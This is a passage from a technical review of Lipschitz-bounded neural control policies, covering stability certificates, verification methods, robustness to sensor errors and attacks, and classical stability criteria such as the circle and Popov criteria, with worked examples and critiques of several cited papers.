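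A separate argument can cover the remaining states. Suppose the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.7x(t) + x(t)². The linear part shrinks the state by 30%, and the squared term changes it by at most |x| times its size. The state therefore shrinks whenever |x| is below 0.3, and the grid is needed only to show that trajectories from farther out reach that interval. With several state variables, an LMI gives a Lyapunov function that decreases in proportion to ‖x‖² under the linear part. A bound on the second derivatives limits the nonlinear part's effect on this function to a multiple of ‖x‖³, which, in a small enough ball around the origin, is smaller than the decrease.

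Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that an initial policy already stabilises a small set of states around the equilibrium. Other methods exclude a ball around the equilibrium and prove only that the state ends up near it.

### The 2017 pendulum

Berkenkamp and colleagues wanted to guarantee stability while the controller was still learning how the plant behaves. They treat the plant as a known model plus an unknown error, and estimate the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for each state and action. The grid test then uses the highest value of v that this uncertainty allows. If the predicted next state can be wrong by s, v can be at most L_v s higher than predicted, and this upper bound must still be more than L_Δτ below the current value of v.

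The algorithm chooses the policy with the largest level set that passes. It then tries informative state-action pairs that can't take the plant out of the region of attraction, updates the model and repeats. As the uncertainty shrinks, more states pass. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, provided the model's confidence intervals are valid.

They used a practical version of the algorithm to train a neural network policy on a simulated inverted pendulum, which never fell during learning. A pendulum has only two state variables, so a grid is computationally feasible. Later work mostly replaced the uniform grid.

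### Cells that adapt

A uniform grid must be as fine as the worst state requires. In the scalar example, suppose the test covers states with |x| between 0.1 and 1 and uses the true constant of 1.02. Near 0.1, v falls by only about 0.005, so a uniform grid needs about 160 cells. If each cell is instead as wide as the decrease at its centre allows, 18 cells are enough, and the widest is more than half a unit across.

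Branch-and-bound algorithms find suitable cells automatically. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) start with one box that contains all the states. To prove that a function Φ is never negative in a box, they evaluate Φ at the centre and subtract its Lipschitz bound times the distance to a corner. If the result is not negative, the box needs no further work. Otherwise, they split it in half along its longest side and test both halves.

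They also use bounds on second and third derivatives, which they compute from the weights of a Lipschitz-bounded network. When the slope at a box's centre is known, the remaining error shrinks with the square of the box's width, which halves the exponent in the worst-case number of boxes. In six dimensions, locating the minimum 100 times more precisely multiplies that number by a trillion with only a Lipschitz bound and by a million with a bound on second derivatives. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

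### Learning the Lyapunov function

Wei and colleagues train two Lipschitz-bounded networks together, one for the policy and one for a Lyapunov function V. Limiting V's Lipschitz constant doesn't rule out any Lyapunov function on a bounded region, because V can be scaled down to meet the limit and will still decrease. The policy's bound does restrict the choice of policies, so they set it at or slightly above the gain of a standard linear controller. The resulting policy bounds are 38 for a pendulum and 84 for a cart-pole. These are large, but the method mainly needs a known bound, not the small one that a small-gain proof requires.

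The plant follows dx/dt = f(x, u) + d, where d is a disturbance of size at most ε(x). A disturbance can raise V at a rate of at most ‖∇V‖ε(x), so training looks for networks that satisfy

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)‖ ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

outside a small ball around the equilibrium, where ω(x) is a small positive margin. Training starts from the linear controller and penalises violations at sampled states. Branch and bound then checks all the other states. The conclusion is that the state eventually stays within a fixed distance of the equilibrium. It can't generally converge to a point, because the disturbance may never stop.

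The policy's Lipschitz bound also makes it possible to treat an error in the model as a disturbance. Suppose the difference between the true plant and the model changes by at most K_x per unit of state and K_u per unit of action, and is zero at the equilibrium. At a distance ‖x‖ from the equilibrium, the action differs from its equilibrium value by at most γ_π‖x‖, where γ_π is the policy's bound. The model error is therefore at most

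(K_x + K_u γ_π) ‖x‖.

With this as ε(x), a successful check covers every plant within the stated error. Suppose the pendulum's motor is up to 1% stronger or weaker than the model assumes. Then K_u = 0.01, and the policy bound of 38 limits the error to 0.38‖x‖. The motor's torque limit of 15 newton-metres also caps the error at 0.15, so the Lipschitz bound is tighter only within 0.4 of the equilibrium. The bound matters most there, because a constant allowance of 0.15 would leave a larger ball where V might rise.

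Wei and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems. The table gives how long a graphics processor took to verify that V decreases, and the share of the state region that each controller's Lyapunov function certifies.

| System | State variables | Verification time | Certified share, learned | Certified share, linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | 71.9% | 23.3% |
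| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s | 62.1% | 50.6% |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | 39.8% | 0.1% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 13 s | 5.4% | 0.2% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 min | – | – |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | – | – |

The speed is an advance over dReal, an older solver that didn't finish the quadrotor's decrease check in six hours. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which propagates bounds through a network, failed on that check for every system except the pendulum. But going from six to eight state variables multiplied the time by almost 70, and Wei and colleagues say verification can become intractable in higher dimensions.

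The certificates for the larger systems cover only very small disturbances. For the quadrotor, the disturbance is a horizontal acceleration of at most 0.003 m/s², about 0.03% of gravity. The algorithm also reports success once it locates the minimum of Φ to within a millionth. For the three largest systems, the required decrease ω(x) near the excluded ball is smaller than a millionth, so a run that ended this way could miss a very slow rise in V.

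### Decrease over several steps

A Lyapunov function must decrease at every step, which makes it hard to find for a policy that somebody has already trained. Long, Cortes and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require only that a weighted average over the next M steps be below the present value:

(1/M) Σ σᵢ V(xᵢ) < V(x), with weights σᵢ ≥ 0 that average at least 1.

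Here xᵢ is the state i steps later. In the two-state loop from the first section, one step can more than double the length of the state, so squared length isn't a Lyapunov function. After five steps, however, the length is at most 0.63 times its initial value. Squared length therefore satisfies the new condition with M = 5 and all the weight on the fifth step.

The condition implies that V falls below its present value within the next M steps, then falls again within M steps of that point, and so on. Long and colleagues also assume that the policy is Lipschitz. The Lipschitz constants of the policy and the plant together limit how far the state can move between these decreases, so a state that starts close to the equilibrium stays close.

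They first applied the idea to discounted problems, where an optimal policy can be unstable. For the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with cost x² + u², the optimal policy is stable when the discount factor exceeds 1/3. An earlier one-step LMI certifies stability only above 0.809. With two steps the threshold drops to 0.623, and with more steps it approaches 1/3.

For trained neural policies, Long and colleagues start from the value function, the estimate of future cost that reinforcement learning produces alongside the policy. They add a correction network and train it together with the weights σᵢ. In one test, the policy has to swing a pendulum back and forth because the motor is too weak to lift it directly. With M = 15, the condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for policies from three learning algorithms. On a cart-pole with M = 20, it held at all of a million sampled states for two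 algorithms. They left out a third cart-pole policy because it didn't stabilise the system from every start.

These tests don't prove stability, although the paper describes the policies as certified. If the 10,000 pendulum states were independent random draws, violations probably occupy less than 0.03% of the region, but they could still exist. A Lipschitz constant could extend the result to the states between samples, but this would require many samples because the constant of a 20-step prediction can be huge. If one step can stretch a difference by a factor of 1.2, twenty steps can stretch it by a factor of 38. In the cart-pole's four dimensions, even a million points correspond to only about 32 per axis.

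Long and colleagues used fixed weights and α,β-CROWN to obtain formal proofs for controllers that they trained together with V. Allowing three steps instead of one raised the certified area for a pendulum from 42.9 to 89.6. The gain was smaller for a path-tracking vehicle, from 21.8 to 23.9, and for a six-state quadrotor, from 103.3 to 113.5. Verification took longer because the program had to bound every intermediate state.

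### Contraction

A Lyapunov function shows that trajectories approach an equilibrium. A closed loop is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially, wherever they start. For example, all solutions of dx/dt = −x + sin t converge to the same oscillation, although none of them settles at a point. Contraction suits a walking robot, which has no fixed state to return to.

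To prove contraction, let δ be a very small difference between two trajectories. It evolves as dδ/dt = A(x)δ, where A is the derivative of the closed loop. Measure its squared length as δᵀM(x)δ, where M(x) is a positive definite matrix called the contraction metric. If

AᵀM + MA + dM/dt + αM

is negative semidefinite at every state, this squared length shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). The metric plays the same role as p in the first section's Lyapunov function, since a good choice can show a steady decrease where ordinary length would rise.

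In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) train such a metric alongside a policy for a four-legged robot. The policy receives sensor data and outputs target joint positions, which a simple controller turns into torques. A second network computes M(x) from the full state, which is available in simulation. Training adds a penalty whenever the distance under M between the robot's state and its desired state shrinks too slowly. The robot doesn't need the metric network after training.

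The paper's main theorem is meant to prove contraction from Lipschitz bounds on the two networks. It assumes smooth dynamics, known bounds on the plant and the sensors, and a bounded region that the robot never leaves. Smoothness is doubtful for a legged robot, because a foot hitting the ground changes the robot's velocity almost instantly. The theorem adds bounds on the plant's own dynamics, the policy's reaction and the change in M. The policy's term is proportional to its Lipschitz bound. According to the theorem, the loop contracts at rate α if the total is less than α.

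This conclusion is wrong. A system that never moves, with dx/dt = 0 and M equal to the identity, is a counterexample. Every term in the total is zero, so the theorem certifies contraction at any positive rate, but two trajectories never get closer. The mistake is that the final bound subtracts α, while the proof adds it to the other terms, as the contraction condition requires. With the correct sign, the bound is always positive, so it can't certify contraction.

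One could repair the bound by replacing the norm of the plant's term with its largest eigenvalue, which is negative if the plant has enough damping. But unstable plants would still be an obstacle, as they are for the small-gain condition. The bound would also have to apply to constant motor commands, under which a robot doing a handstand falls over.

Zinage and colleagues also give a bound of d√χ/α on the eventual distance between trajectories under a disturbance of size at most d, where χ is the ratio of the upper to the lower bound on M's eigenvalues. Under their contraction condition the bound should be twice as large, because when a squared length shrinks at rate α, the length shrinks at rate α/2.

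The robot results are strong evidence for the training method. In the main task, a Unitree Go1 robot does a handstand on a moving platform and has to stay within 0.8 metres of its starting point. The new method failed far less often than the adaptive method RMA and ordinary PPO in both the paper's table and its text, although the two give different figures without explanation. The table lists no failures in 2,500 episodes for the new method, 20% for RMA and 99% for PPO, while the text gives failure rates of 10%, 38% and 89%. The new method also kept the robot within 0.8 metres of its starting point in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, which were not part of its training.

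Replacing the learned metric with the identity matrix made every episode fail, so the metric affects what the policy learns. But training penalises violations only at the states it visits. Without a valid bound for the states in between, only experiments show that the robot is stable.

### Can the plant's constant be known?

The grid test needs the Lipschitz constant of the true plant, and Wei and colleagues' treatment of model error needs the Lipschitz constants of the difference between plant and model. Both leave finding these constants as a separate problem. Data alone can't solve it, because the slopes between measurements give only a lower bound on each constant.

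Suppose the unknown function is 1.5 sin q for q between −π and π, plus a bump 0.001 wide whose sides have a slope of 10. A hundred random samples miss the bump about 98% of the time. When they do, the data are the same as for 1.5 sin q alone, so every method of estimating the Lipschitz constant from those samples will give the same answer for both functions. The true constant is 1.5 without the bump and at least 8.5 with it.

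Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2020) estimate the Lipschitz constant probabilistically in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*. They compute the slopes between pairs of samples and place a small smooth curve around each slope. The sum of these curves approximates the distribution of slopes, and the estimate is the largest slope at which the sum is above a small threshold. The estimate is usually larger than any observed slope because the curves extend beyond the largest one.

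Chakrabarty and colleagues use the estimated Lipschitz constant in an LMI that covers every unknown term with that constant or a smaller one. The LMI yields a linear controller that stabilises the plant if the estimate isn't too low, but it may have no solution if the estimate is far too high.

In tests on five functions of one variable, every estimate of the Lipschitz constant from at least 100 samples was above the true value. For |cos πx|, whose constant is 3.14, the average estimate was 3.36 with 100 samples and 3.25 with 500. The tests used exact function values. Measurement errors of up to 0.01 could make the slope between two samples 0.001 apart wrong by as much as 20.

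The stability proof needs an estimate at or above the true Lipschitz constant, but the theorem shows only that, with enough random samples, the largest observed slope is probably not far below it. The required number of samples depends on the unknown function and grows quickly with the number of variables. Halving the allowed shortfall takes about twice as many samples for one variable and about 2,000 times as many for six. The theorem also assumes that the samples surround a place where the function is steepest.

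Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their controllers as stabilising with high probability, but the part of the argument that would justify this relies on the tests. Berkenkamp and colleagues make the assumptions behind their confidence intervals more explicit, because they use a Gaussian process, which requires a stated prior on the plant's smoothness. The stated probability is only as reliable as that prior, and their grid test still takes the plant's Lipschitz constant as given.

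Physics can supply a proven Lipschitz constant if the form of the equations is known. For a pendulum at most one metre long with a mass of at most 1.1 kg, the torque from gravity changes by at most 10.8 newton-metres per radian, whatever the exact length and mass. Friction and contact are harder to bound this way because their equations are usually approximations.

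## Lipschitz policies under sensor errors and attacks

Most of the stability proofs so far assume that the policy observes the true state. Real sensors make errors, and an attacker who controls the sensors can choose the most damaging ones. If the policy has Lipschitz bound L and the observation is wrong by at most e, the action changes by at most Le. A guarantee about the trajectory or the total reward also requires facts about the plant, because small changes in the action can add up over a long run.

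### Policies that pick from a list of actions

If a policy scores several actions and picks the highest-scoring one, each decision has a certified radius, just like a classifier's prediction. The controller can compute this radius at the observation it receives, without access to the true state. If the radius exceeds the sensor error bound e, the true state lies within it and would produce the same action.

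If this check passes at every step, the sensor errors do not affect the run or its total reward. The first action is the same as with perfect sensors, so the second state is the same too, and so on to the end.

Requiring the action to stay the same at every visited state is much stricter than requiring a good total reward, because two actions often have nearly equal scores where the choice between them hardly matters. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the policy applies a push of 0.1 toward zero based on an observation that can be wrong by up to 0.05. Starting at 0.03, the state alternates between 0.03 and −0.07 if the sensors are perfect. An error at 0.03 can reverse the push, so the check for an unchanged action fails at least every second step. However, no sequence of errors can drive the state farther than 0.15 from zero.

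### How action errors accumulate

To bound the trajectory, compare a run that has observation errors with a run that starts in the same state and has none. Let d(t) be the distance between their states at time t. Two things can increase it in one step. The closed loop multiplies the existing distance by at most c, its own Lipschitz constant, which describes how the next state depends on the present one when observations are correct. The observation error also changes the action by up to Le, which moves the next state by up to bLe if the plant amplifies changes in the action by at most b. So

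d(t+1) ≤ c d(t) + bLe.

Starting from d(0) = 0 and applying this t times gives

d(t) ≤ bLe (1 + c + c² + … + c^(t−1)).

If L = 2, e = 0.01 and b = 1, each step adds at most 0.02 to the deviation. With c = 0.9, the sum in brackets never reaches 10, so the deviation stays below 0.2. With c = 1, the bound on the deviation grows to 2 after 100 steps, and with c = 1.1 it grows to about 2,756. The bound on the action is the same in all three cases, but it is useful over a long run only if c < 1, so that the loop shrinks old errors at each step.

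For this reason, a policy with a smaller Lipschitz constant can be more sensitive to sensor errors. The pole from the first section, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), stays upright under both u = −0.3x and u = −1.2x. With u = −0.3x, c = 0.9 and a constant sensor error e shifts the state by 3e. With u = −1.2x, the Lipschitz constant is four times as large, but c = 0, so the same error shifts the state by at most 1.2e.

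With several state variables, c can exceed 1 even when the loop is stable. The first section's two-state loop has c = 2.12, so the bound grows without limit. But adding up the effects of past errors shows that action errors of 0.02 never move the state by more than 0.19. A better measure of distance, such as one taken from a Lyapunov function, removes much of the discrepancy between the bound and the actual effect.

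Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, prove the same recursion for a policy that imitates an expert. They treat the difference between imitator and expert as another action error. If this difference is at most ε, Le + ε replaces Le, and c describes the expert's loop.

Their theorem also has a condition that keeps the state inside the region where the imitator is known to be accurate. This condition implies that the expert's loop shortens the state vector at every step, but the loop in their vehicle example can't do this. There, the controls change the vehicle's speed but affect its position only one step later. If the vehicle is stationary and one metre off course, it will still be one metre off course after the next step, whatever the controller does. The loop may well be stable, but proving it would require a different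 measure of distance.

### What a bound on the reward requires

If the reward is Lipschitz, a small deviation in the trajectory causes only a limited loss of reward. In the example with c = 0.9, the state deviates by at most 0.2. The observation then differs from the error-free state by at most 0.21, so the action deviates by at most 0.42. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of state plus 1 per unit of action, each step loses at most 0.62. But if a robot gets no more reward after it falls, a tiny deviation near the point of falling can make it lose all later reward.

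Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, bound the loss without assuming stability. For a policy that chooses actions at random, they define L so that an observation error of size e moves at most a share Le of the probability from some actions to others. Let rewards lie between 0 and R, and let γ be the discount factor. The worst consequence of a changed action is the loss of all future reward, which is worth at most R/(1 − γ). This can happen at every step, and adding the steps with their discounts gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The loss is therefore at most

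R L e / (1 − γ)².

No policy's total reward can exceed R/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative once Le reaches 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the bound is useful only if errors shift less than 1% of the probability. One policy that Wu and colleagues tested balances a pole by choosing between two actions. With a network bound of 10 and errors of 0.1, their formula gives Le = 2, which is 200 times the limit of 0.01.

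Their version for deterministic policies doesn't apply to the other three tasks they tested, which involve simulated walking robots. It assumes that the probabilities of the next states change gradually with the action. In a simulator without randomness, each action leads to a single next state, and two slightly different actions usually lead to different ones. The probability of each of these states then jumps between 0 and 1, however close the actions are, so no finite Lipschitz constant satisfies the assumption.

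Randomized smoothing can give a lower bound on the reward without requiring a Lipschitz bound on the network or a stable closed loop. Wu and colleagues report that Kumar, Levine and Feizi used it in 2021 to guarantee that a smoothed policy's average total reward stays above a threshold when the observation errors are limited.

Adding random noise to a controller's observations can limit the damage from an attack because smoothed probabilities have a Lipschitz property. Suppose the controller adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to every observation, and 80% of runs reach some target reward. An attacker then adds an error of 0.01 at each of 100 steps. Together, these errors form a vector of Euclidean length 0.1, or half a standard deviation of the noise. If the attacker fixes the errors in advance, at least 63% of runs will still reach the target. Extending this guarantee to errors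 that react to the run requires a further proof.

The smoothing guarantee weakens as the run gets longer. Over 10,000 steps, the same errors have a combined length of 1, or five standard deviations, and the guaranteed share falls to almost nothing. In the stable loop above, the deviation stays below 0.2 for any number of steps. The smoothing guarantee also covers only the policy with the noise added, and the noise can lower the policy's reward in normal operation.

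### The pendulum and Pong

Barbara and colleagues measured how much Lipschitz bounds help in practice. In the first section's pendulum experiment, a policy with a bound of 4 earned almost as much reward as the unconstrained policy and still worked under a delay that made the unconstrained one fail. At sharp boundaries between states, the unconstrained policy switches from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other. This is optimal with perfect sensors, but near a boundary even a tiny error reverses the torque. A delay has a similar effect because the policy reacts to where the pendulum was 0.1 seconds ago.

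They also attacked both policies with observation errors of length 0.11, chosen by gradient descent through the simulator to lower the reward. The unconstrained policy could no longer hold the pendulum upright, while the bounded one held it with minor oscillations. With a bound of 4, an error of this size changes the torque by at most 0.44 newton-metres, compared with 2 for a full reversal.

Across ten training runs for each Lipschitz bound, lowering the bound made the policies more robust to delays and attacks, until it reached 3. The policies with a bound of 3 performed worse in the closed loop, and they were the only ones that didn't reach about the same final reward in training. Barbara and colleagues attribute this to the task, whose optimal policy isn't smooth, so a tightly bounded network may be unable to represent any good policy.

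In the video game Pong, the policy receives images and moves a paddle. The score is the policy's goals minus the opponent's, with a maximum of 21. An unconstrained network scored 20.1. The table gives the average scores without attacks for policies with four kinds of Lipschitz layer.

| Layer | Bound 5 | Bound 10 | Bound 20 | Bound 60 | Bound 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | −20.2 | −19.4 | −18.7 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
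| Almost-orthogonal (AOL) | −18.9 | −16.9 | −9.3 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 13.6 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 |
| Sandwich | 17.5 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.6 | 20.2 |

Policies with spectrally normalised or almost-orthogonal layers never won at Lipschitz bounds of 20 or less, while policies with Cayley or Sandwich layers won at every bound tested. Barbara and colleagues suggest that the first two kinds of layer restrict training to very smooth networks that can't play well.

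Smoothness alone can't explain why the losing policies failed. A search for the steepest pair of inputs found Lipschitz constants of at least 6.1 for spectral normalisation at bound 20 and at least 7.6 for almost-orthogonal layers. The Sandwich policies with a proven bound of 5 are smoother than both, yet they won easily. The losing policies must therefore be limited by which smooth networks their layers can represent, or by how hard those layers are to train.

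How tight the bound is also doesn't determine how robust a policy is. At bound 10, the search found a Lipschitz constant of at least 9.0 for Cayley policies and 6.9 for Sandwich policies, yet the Sandwich policies scored higher and were more robust. An attacker had to change the image by a Euclidean length of 19.5 to make the unconstrained network lose and 154 to make the Cayley policies lose. The Sandwich policies still won at 200, the largest length reported. They also withstood the most random noise and, although their bound is Euclidean, the largest attacks as measured by the maximum change to any one pixel.

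All of this robustness was measured, not certified. Gradients don't pass through the Pong simulator, so the attacks there maximised the change in the policy's output at each step rather than the loss of points. Barbara and colleagues point out that such an attack searches for the policy's local Lipschitz constant. It therefore tests the guarantee about the action more directly than the one about the reward. Changing the output may not lose any points while the puck is far away, and a better attack might make the policy lose with smaller errors. The results are also averages over only four training runs for each kind of policy.

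### Imitating an expert

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on recorded states and the expert's actions in them. A Lipschitz bound is useful even with perfect sensors, because it limits the policy's error between the recorded states. Suppose the expert has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, the policy has a bound of 1, and their actions differ by at most 0.02 in the recorded states. At a distance of 0.1 from the nearest recorded state, the expert's action can change by at most 0.05 and the policy's by at most 0.1, so the two differ by at most 0.17. The number of recordings needed to keep every state that close to a recorded one grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as with the grids in the previous section.

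A tight bound can also prevent the imitator from copying the expert. In Al Makdah and colleagues' vehicle example, the expert has a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. An imitator with a bound of 1 copied it exactly, while one with a bound of 0.1 followed the reference path poorly. With measurement errors of up to 0.5, the expert and its exact copy performed worse, while the tightly bounded imitator's performance hardly changed. A simulated two-wheeled robot showed the same pattern, with a Lipschitz constant of 16.65 for the expert and bounds of 50 and 0.5 for the imitators.

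Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that robustness may come only at the expense of normal performance. But a controller that performs poorly without sensor errors is robust only in a weak sense if the errors hardly change its performance. The trade-off also isn't universal. On the unstable pole, moving from u = −0.3x to u = −1.2x makes the state settle faster and reduces the effect of sensor errors.

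Wu and colleagues trained policy networks to imitate experts on four standard simulated tasks. They gave each layer a trainable limit and penalised the network when the product of the limits exceeded a target. They tested the policies under several kinds of error, including errors from a second network trained to change the policy's actions as much as possible. The table gives the average reward without errors and under the most damaging kind.

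| Task | Error size | Ordinary, no errors | Ordinary, worst errors | Lipschitz, no errors | Lipschitz, worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 3,340 | 889 | 3,330 | 1,094 |
| Walker | 0.03 | 4,378 | 1,394 | 4,370 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5,399 | 2,348 | 5,313 | 3,548 |
| Cart-pole | 0.10 | 483 | 186 | 473 | 207 |

The Lipschitz policies lost at most 2% of their reward in normal operation and did better under attack on every task. The improvement was large for the humanoid and the walker but small for the cart-pole, where the Lipschitz policy still lost more than half its reward. Results varied widely between episodes. For the walker, the standard deviation under attack exceeded 1,500 for both policies. A competing method, which penalises changes in the action under simulated attacks during training, did about as well as ordinary cloning in the worst case.

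### Bounded trajectories without a Lipschitz constant

A loop can stay within safe limits even when its policy's Lipschitz constant is far too large for the small-gain condition. An example is the plant x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) with the policy u = tanh(3y), where y is the observation. The plant has a gain of 2 from actions to states and the policy has Lipschitz constant 3, so the product is 6. But tanh never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so a state that starts at zero stays between −2 and 2, however wrong the observations are.

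In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) certify that a system's observations stay within a fixed range. They start with a range of possible observations and propagate bounds through the network to find the range of actions it can produce. They then use the plant model and the largest allowed disturbance to compute the range of next observations. If this new range fits inside the first, no trajectory that starts there can leave it. Otherwise, they enlarge the first range and try again.

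The certificate shows that the state stays bounded, but not that it converges. In the tanh example, the policy makes the equilibrium at zero unstable because small deviations grow by a factor of about 3.5 at every step. Wang and colleagues argue that the difference between boundedness and convergence matters little when errors persist, since the state then keeps moving even in a stable loop.

Since the method needs only the range of the actions, it also covers policies with no Lipschitz constant, such as those that round each action to one of a few levels. For an unstable plant, it splits the policy into a linear part that stabilises the plant and a remainder, then applies the same argument to the remainder. Every loop that passes the corresponding Lipschitz test provably passes this method's test too.

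On a linear cart-pole model whose angle sensor has errors, the Lipschitz test certified errors of up to 0.014 degrees. The new method certified errors 5.3 times as large, provided the pole could lean by up to 0.7 degrees, but that is still only about 0.07 degrees. The comparison favours the Lipschitz test, because its local constant came from sampling and may be too low for a valid proof.

The same experiment shows that random tests can underestimate the effect of an attack. Random sensor errors of up to 0.07 degrees never moved the pole by more than about 0.07 degrees in a million simulated steps. An attack with errors of the same size moved it by 0.44 degrees.

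Wang and colleagues construct the attack by calculating how an error at each earlier time affects the angle at a chosen final time, then choosing each error's sign so that the effects add up. In the loop x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) + w(t), for example, a constant error of 1 shifts the state by only 0.53, while errors that alternate between 1 and −1 drive it to nearly 10. Random errors are very unlikely to follow such a pattern for long.

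### Smooth policies for robots

Roboticists often limit a policy's Lipschitz constant because rapidly changing commands wear out motors and shake the robot. *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies two causes of such commands, noisy observations and a policy that isn't smooth. Its network addresses the first with a trainable filter layer that suppresses the frequencies where noise dominates, and the second with a controller layer that has a penalty on its derivative. Song and colleagues report better noise robustness and smoother actions than earlier methods in simulations and on real hardware.

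Many of these methods encourage smoothness without proving a Lipschitz bound. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, penalises the average of

‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

over recorded states s and actions a, where π(a|s) is the probability density of choosing a in state s. If the policy adds Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ to a mean action, the expected penalty at each state is the sum of the squared entries of the mean action's derivative, divided by σ². An average can hide steep places. For a single input and output with σ = 1, a slope of 10 in 1% of the states and zero elsewhere gives the same penalty as a slope of 1 everywhere. Increasing σ also lowers the penalty without making the mean action any smoother.

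*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) compares the action in each state with the average action over all states that could have followed the previous one. The method therefore focuses on differences between states that the robot might confuse or reach, but it too relies on a training penalty.

Other methods do give a proven bound on the network. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies spectral normalisation to the policy network. *TACO* (2025), a method for acrobatic drones, limits the norm of each layer to k. With n layers, the bound is kⁿ times the norms of the input and output scaling. By the argument above, neither bound limits how far the robot or drone strays unless the closed loop is also stable.

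A Lipschitz bound can also control how stiffly a robot responds to being pushed, since a policy that reacts less to a displacement pushes back less. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) uses one this way. According to the paper, earlier humanoid work aimed mainly to reduce oscillation and typically applied the same bound in every direction.

A Lipschitz penalty may be no better than simpler methods at producing smooth motion. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast a simulated humanoid's commands change on flat ground. For the upper body, the average was 4.57 with a basic smoothness penalty, 1.76 with a Lipschitz penalty and 1.72 with a fuller set of smoothness rewards. For the lower body, the averages were, in the same order, 11.99, 8.75 and 5.92.

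Panchal and colleagues' own method sets separate limits for the upper and lower body on how fast commands change, and on joint speed, acceleration and torque. During training, it cuts off future reward with a probability that rises as the robot approaches or exceeds a limit. This lowered the upper-body figure to 0.65. They argue that Lipschitz methods limit the policy's sensitivity and not the motion itself. If a policy has a Lipschitz bound of 2 and the observed state changes by 3 units per second, the command can still change by up to 6 units per second. Their limits aren't certificates either, because training discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

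## How conservative the stability certificates are

A stability test relies on a description of the policy, such as a Lipschitz bound, and its conclusion must hold for every policy that fits that description. If any of those policies would make the loop unstable, a sound test must fail, even if the trained policy would keep the loop stable. Whether a test is too strict therefore depends on which controllers it has to cover. On one simple plant, three classical tests certify slopes of up to 1, 4 and 8, and most of the difference comes from their different assumptions about the policy.

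### One plant, three tests

The plant is a chain of three identical lags. The action u enters at one end, and the policy observes y = x₃ at the other:

dx₁/dt = u − x₁,  dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂,  dx₃/dt = x₂ − x₃.

One can picture a heater that warms a plate, which warms the air, which warms a thermometer. Control engineers write this plant as 1/(s + 1)³. If the input is a sine wave with a frequency of ω radians per second, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency. The complex number

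G(jω) = 1/(1 + jω)³, where j is the square root of −1,

gives the change in amplitude by its size and the shift in timing by its angle.

The small-gain condition uses only the size of the plant's frequency response, which is 1/(1 + ω²)^(3/2) at frequency ω. This is largest for a constant input (ω = 0), where it equals 1. The plant's gain is therefore 1, and the condition certifies every policy with a Lipschitz constant L below 1.

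That set includes policies that turn the heat up when the room is already too warm. Suppose instead that somebody has proved that the policy always pushes back. Then u = −p, where p = φ(y) has the same sign as y and is at most k times as large. At every moment p(ky − p) ≥ 0, which means that py ≥ p²/k. The output is y = d − Gp, where d is what the plant would do with no control and Gp is its response to p. Multiplying by p and integrating up to any time T gives

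(1/k) ∫p² dt ≤ ∫p d dt − ∫p · Gp dt.

The signal p is a combination of sine waves, and for each of them the average of p · Gp is the real part of G(jω) times the average of p². The real part is (1 − 3ω²)/(1 + ω²)³, and its lowest value is −1/4, at ω = 1. So

(1/k − 1/4) ∫p² dt ≤ ∫p d dt.

The right side is at most the energy of p times the energy of d. If k is below 4, this bounds the energy of p for every T, and the state converges to zero as in the small-gain proof. This argument is a special case of the circle criterion.

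Popov's criterion uses one more fact, that the policy doesn't change over time. Let Φ(y) be the area under the graph of φ between 0 and y, which is never negative. Φ changes at the rate p · dy/dt, so the integral of p · dy/dt is at least −Φ(y(0)), however the output moves. Adding this to the earlier inequality gives

(1/k) ∫p² dt ≤ ∫p (y + dy/dt) dt + Φ(y(0)).

The third lag's equation is y + dy/dt = x₂, so only two lags now separate the action from the signal in the integral. The real part of 1/(1 + jω)² is (1 − ω²)/(1 + ω²)², which never falls below −1/8. The same steps then prove stability for every k below 8. Popov's criterion allows any positive multiple of dy/dt, and a multiple of 1 is best for this plant.

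No test can certify a Lipschitz bound above 8, because the policy u = −8y sustains an oscillation that never decays. At ω = √3, each of the three lags halves the oscillation's amplitude and delays it by 60 degrees. Together they divide the amplitude by 8 and invert the signal, and the policy restores it exactly by multiplying by −8.

Popov's criterion also proves stability for the swing from the section on partial derivatives, where the LMI had no solution even though every fixed policy was stable. With a multiple of 5, the real part is positive at every frequency, so any fixed policy that pushes the swing back toward the middle meets the criterion, however steep the policy is.

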